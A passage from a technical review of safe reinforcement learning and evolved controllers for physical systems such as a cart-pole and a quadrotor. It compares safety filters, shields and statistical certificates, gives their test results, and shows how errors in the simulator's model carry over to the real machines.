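With a safety budget of zero, the order reversed. The modified Gaussian-process methods did best, and violation avoidance did very badly because an early unsafe trial ended its search. Violation avoidance rejects a candidate only if the most similar earlier trial was unsafe, and with a budget of zero, there is no unsafe trial until the search is over. It therefore never rejects a candidate and works exactly like the algorithm that ignores safety.

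Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimisers in general, but could become safe with a good check on each candidate before its trial. A Gaussian process could provide that check for a controller with a few adjustable gains. This form of SafeOpt lists the possible settings on a grid, so a neural network has too many weights for it. Kim and colleagues used 500 points for each of two variables, or 250,000 in total. At 500 points per weight, the smallest cart-pole network mentioned earlier, with about 19 weights, would need about 10⁵¹ points.

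### A filter that learns its model

SafeOpt has to assess the safety of a whole controller before running it. With a filter on actions, an untested network of any size can run, but the filter needs a model of the machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a filter that learns this model from the trials it protects. Although it is called a shield, it works like the simplex filters described earlier, by switching to a backup controller.

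The Gaussian process here predicts how the machine's state will change after each action. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with very high probability, and the filter checks the whole ellipsoid instead of a single predicted state. The ellipsoids are large where data are scarce, which makes the filter strict. As data accumulate, the ellipsoids shrink and the filter lets more actions through.

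Calculating the ellipsoids directly avoids a great deal of simulation. A program that simulated random outcomes would need about 46,000 runs without a failure before every action to confirm, with 99% confidence, a risk of at most one in 10,000. The direct calculation is still slow. In a timing test on the cart-pole, choosing an action took more than a second when the filter predicted ten steps ahead, but a cart that acts 50 times per second has only 0.02 seconds for each choice.

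The safety proof adds up the risk allowed at each step, so a risk of one in 10,000 per step gives a total risk of at most 10% over 1,000 steps. The proof assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated and that the predicted states follow a bell curve. Goodall and Belardinelli used statistical tests to check the bell-curve assumption. Most predictions for the cart-pole passed, but in a task with an obstacle, every prediction from 12 to 20 steps ahead failed. Tests with 5,000 samples can detect departures from the curve that are too small to matter, but a filter that allows only one-in-10,000 risks depends on the curve's far tails, where departures matter most.

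In simulation, the filtered controllers were safe in every test at the end of training on all ten tasks, with results averaged over five runs. The main results do not include the total number of violations during training, which would matter more on a real machine. Some violations did occur, because the filter let unsafe actions through before its model was accurate. The algorithm also begins by filling its memory with random experience, and a real machine would need separate protection during this stage.

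The filter sometimes left little room for learning. On a cart-pole task that rewards steady movement, controllers with the filter scored 30.7, compared with 152 for CPO, which was safe 98% of the time. On a simulated hopping robot, the filter intervened at every step, so the learned controller never acted. The robot still got the full 1,000 points for staying upright.

Although this method learns its model, engineers must also supply a backup controller before training starts and specify the region in which that controller can keep the system. For the hopping robot, they derived the backup controller from the simulator's own equations.

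### When the backup has to learn too

In a later paper, *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli also train the backup controller. One network or table learns the task, and another, the backup, learns to minimize the probability of a violation. The program allows an action only if the estimated probability of a later violation, with the backup in control from the next step, is below a threshold. It gives rejected actions a value of zero, which makes the task controller less likely to choose them again.

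RECREG has three versions. One is given the true probability of every transition, one estimates these probabilities by counting observed transitions, and one learns the risk of each action without a model. Only the version given the true probabilities is guaranteed to be safe from the first step.

With estimated probabilities, small errors can add up. If the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most α, its prediction for H steps ahead can be wrong by up to Hα. An error of 1% per step could therefore hide a risk of 30 percentage points over 30 steps. To keep the total error to ε′, the theory requires a number of visits to every combination of state and action that grows as

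(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, four actions, ten steps, ε′ = 1% and δ = 1%, this is about a billion visits to each combination, before any constant factor. These visits have to include the dangerous actions. The guarantee therefore begins only after the machine has been through the accidents that it was meant to prevent, unless a simulator supplies the data.

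The bound is a worst case, and the method needs far less data in practice. Goodall and Belardinelli ran each version with ten random seeds on small tasks. On a Pac-Man game with a safety target of 99%, the results at the end of training were:

| What the program knows | Safe episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Estimated probabilities | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| No model | 89.4% | 0.912 |

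Without the true probabilities, the program lost either most of the return or a good deal of safety. The loss was much smaller on most of the other tasks, which have fewer states.

For tasks with camera images, RECREG predicts the future with a large neural network, and the proofs no longer apply directly. In one Safety Gym task, it violated the rule at a rate of 0.5%, compared with 5.6% for the same learner without protection, but its return was also lower, at 17.3 compared with 22.2. If the rate counts steps, that is about five violations per 1,000-step episode instead of 56. This is a large improvement in a simulator, but few owners of a real robot would accept five collisions per episode.

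### Evolved controllers on real hardware

SMC-ES and Curr-ES avoid this problem by confining unsafe trials to a simulator. Curcio and colleagues then moved their final controllers, certified for the enlarged regions, to a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor without further training.

They compared three controllers: the linear one that Curr-ES uses to find its first region, an evolved network, and an evolved network trained with random noise on its sensors and motors. The cart started at different distances from the centre, and a powerful fan disturbed some of the runs. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. The table gives the number of steps each controller took to settle:

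| Starting distance | Fan | Linear | Evolved | Evolved with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | Off | 953 | 770 | 58 |
| 0.20 m | Off | 1,000 | 699 | 72 |
| 0.28 m | Off | 967 | 941 | 85 |
| 0.10 m | On | 922 | 910 | 72 |
| 0.20 m | On | 969 | 948 | 86 |
| 0.28 m | On | 118 | 1,000 | 62 |

Training with noise made by far the largest difference. The network evolved without noise was only somewhat better than the linear controller, and in one case it was much worse. Curcio and colleagues do not report the spread of these times, and the linear controller's 118 steps in the last row suggest that single runs can vary widely.

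The quadrotor flew between waypoints in a cage measuring 4 × 4 × 2.5 metres. The network trained with noise had the smoothest flight and the smallest tracking error, with the fan on or off. The other evolved network finished faster but strayed further from the path. The linear controller was slow in still air and failed when the fan was on. Training for the quadrotor took 31.5 hours with noise and 14.3 hours without it.

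These tests show that evolved controllers can work on real machines, but not that they transfer better than reinforcement-learned ones. Curcio and colleagues put only certified controllers on the hardware, which excluded their reinforcement-learned controllers because those had failed the test in simulation. Reinforcement-learned controllers can also transfer, as with the humanoid trained with CBF-RL.

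Engineers often train a large network and then compress it to fit a small computer. Compression changes the network's actions, so a certificate for the original no longer applies. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* avoids this problem by evolving networks that are small from the start. Forty of these networks ran on a microcontroller, each using 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes of memory and less than 2.6% of the time available between actions.

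### Why certified controllers still failed

Some controllers passed the statistical test and then failed on a different system. Curcio and colleagues tried the networks from the first stage of Curr-ES, which had certificates for the small starting region. On the real cart-pole, the first-stage network trained without noise could not stabilise the pole. For the quadrotor, they used a more detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer, where neither first-stage network completed the course and the one trained with noise crashed.

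The final networks did better, and Curcio and colleagues propose using the size of the certified region to judge whether a controller is ready for real use. This is plausible, since a controller that can recover from many states has more room for error. But the final networks had also trained for longer, which could have helped in other ways, and the evidence comes from only two machines.

The small quadrotor networks from October 2026 are a clearer example of simulation results failing to carry over to a real machine. The networks produced by the evolution strategy alone flew the real course. Those it evolved on top of a linear controller had done better in simulation, passing the test at every size, but they crashed on the real drone at both 50 and 100 actions per second. The certificate allowed failures in up to 1% of runs, so both crashes are unlikely to be bad luck.

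The certificates were still valid, because they describe runs in the simulator. For the real machine, the most that follows is

Pr(failure on the machine) ≤ Pr(failure in the simulator) + D,

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any event during a run. More simulated tests can reduce the first term, but they provide no information about D. Even a small error in the model can make D large. By the same sum as in RECREG, an error of 0.1% per step could add 50 percentage points over 500 steps, which is ten seconds of flight at 50 actions per second.

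Noise in the simulator covers only part of this difference. The training noise was 5% on the sensors and 1% on the motors, with a new random value at every step. Such errors largely cancel out over time, and the average of independent 1% errors over 50 steps is typically about 0.14%. But a motor that is 1% weaker than modeled stays 1% weaker for the whole flight. Delays and air currents near the ground also last longer than one step.

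The linear controller, which came from an approximate model, probably added to the problem. The network learned corrections that suited the simulated drone, which may have been wrong for the real one. Curcio and colleagues had found that the linear controller coped badly with differences between the model and the real drone. This explanation fits the crashes, but only tests that changed one part at a time could confirm it. Evolution can also adapt a controller to errors in the simulator, and starting from a controller that performs well in simulation does not prevent this.

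### How model error reaches each safeguard

Model error changes a shield's risk estimate for each action. The error grows with the number of steps that the shield looks ahead, but engineers can allow for it if they know its size. For example, an error of up to 0.2% per step can add up to 2% over ten steps, so a shield with a threshold of 5% should block any action with an estimated risk above 3%. The intervals described earlier make this adjustment automatically. Neither method accounts for outcomes that the model treats as impossible. The program can check for these while the machine runs, and a single one shows that the proof no longer applies.

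A barrier filter measures the machine's state again before every action, so errors in its model do not accumulate in the same way. Suppose the filter limits a robot's speed towards a wall to κh, where h is the remaining margin, and wind adds up to e to that speed. Then

dh/dt ≥ −κh − e,

and h can never fall below −e/κ if it starts above that value. With κ = 2 and e = 0.2, the robot can pass the boundary by at most 0.1. The designer can place the boundary 0.1 before the wall, or subtract 0.2 from the permitted speed. Stronger wind than expected weakens the protection gradually, as a value of 0.4 would take the robot 0.2 past the boundary. The program can also compare the measured change in h with the predicted one and increase e when they disagree. An error in the measured position is harder to detect, because it affects the margin and the check at the same time.

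A statistical certificate makes no corrections while the machine runs, so its safety margins have to be built into the test. Engineers can vary the simulated mass, friction, motor strength and delay between runs, keeping each value fixed within a run. They can also set stricter limits in the test than the real machine needs. This helps only if the simulated ranges include the real machine's values.

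Monitoring a controller from Curr-ES can take little computation. Its region is an ellipsoid described by a matrix P, so the program can check whether a state s is inside by comparing sᵀPs with 1. The program can hand control to a backup when the machine leaves the region, or when its movements differ persistently from the simulator's predictions. The backup needs its own evidence of safety, because it could also fail, as the linear controller did in front of the fan.

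Engineers can also repeat the test on the real machine. For the cart, 459 clean runs of 20 seconds would take about two and a half hours, plus the time to reset it, and would support the same 1% limit under the test conditions. A drone might not survive a single failure, and its battery limits the number of flights. After 44 clean flights, engineers could conclude with 99% confidence only that its failure rate is below 10%.
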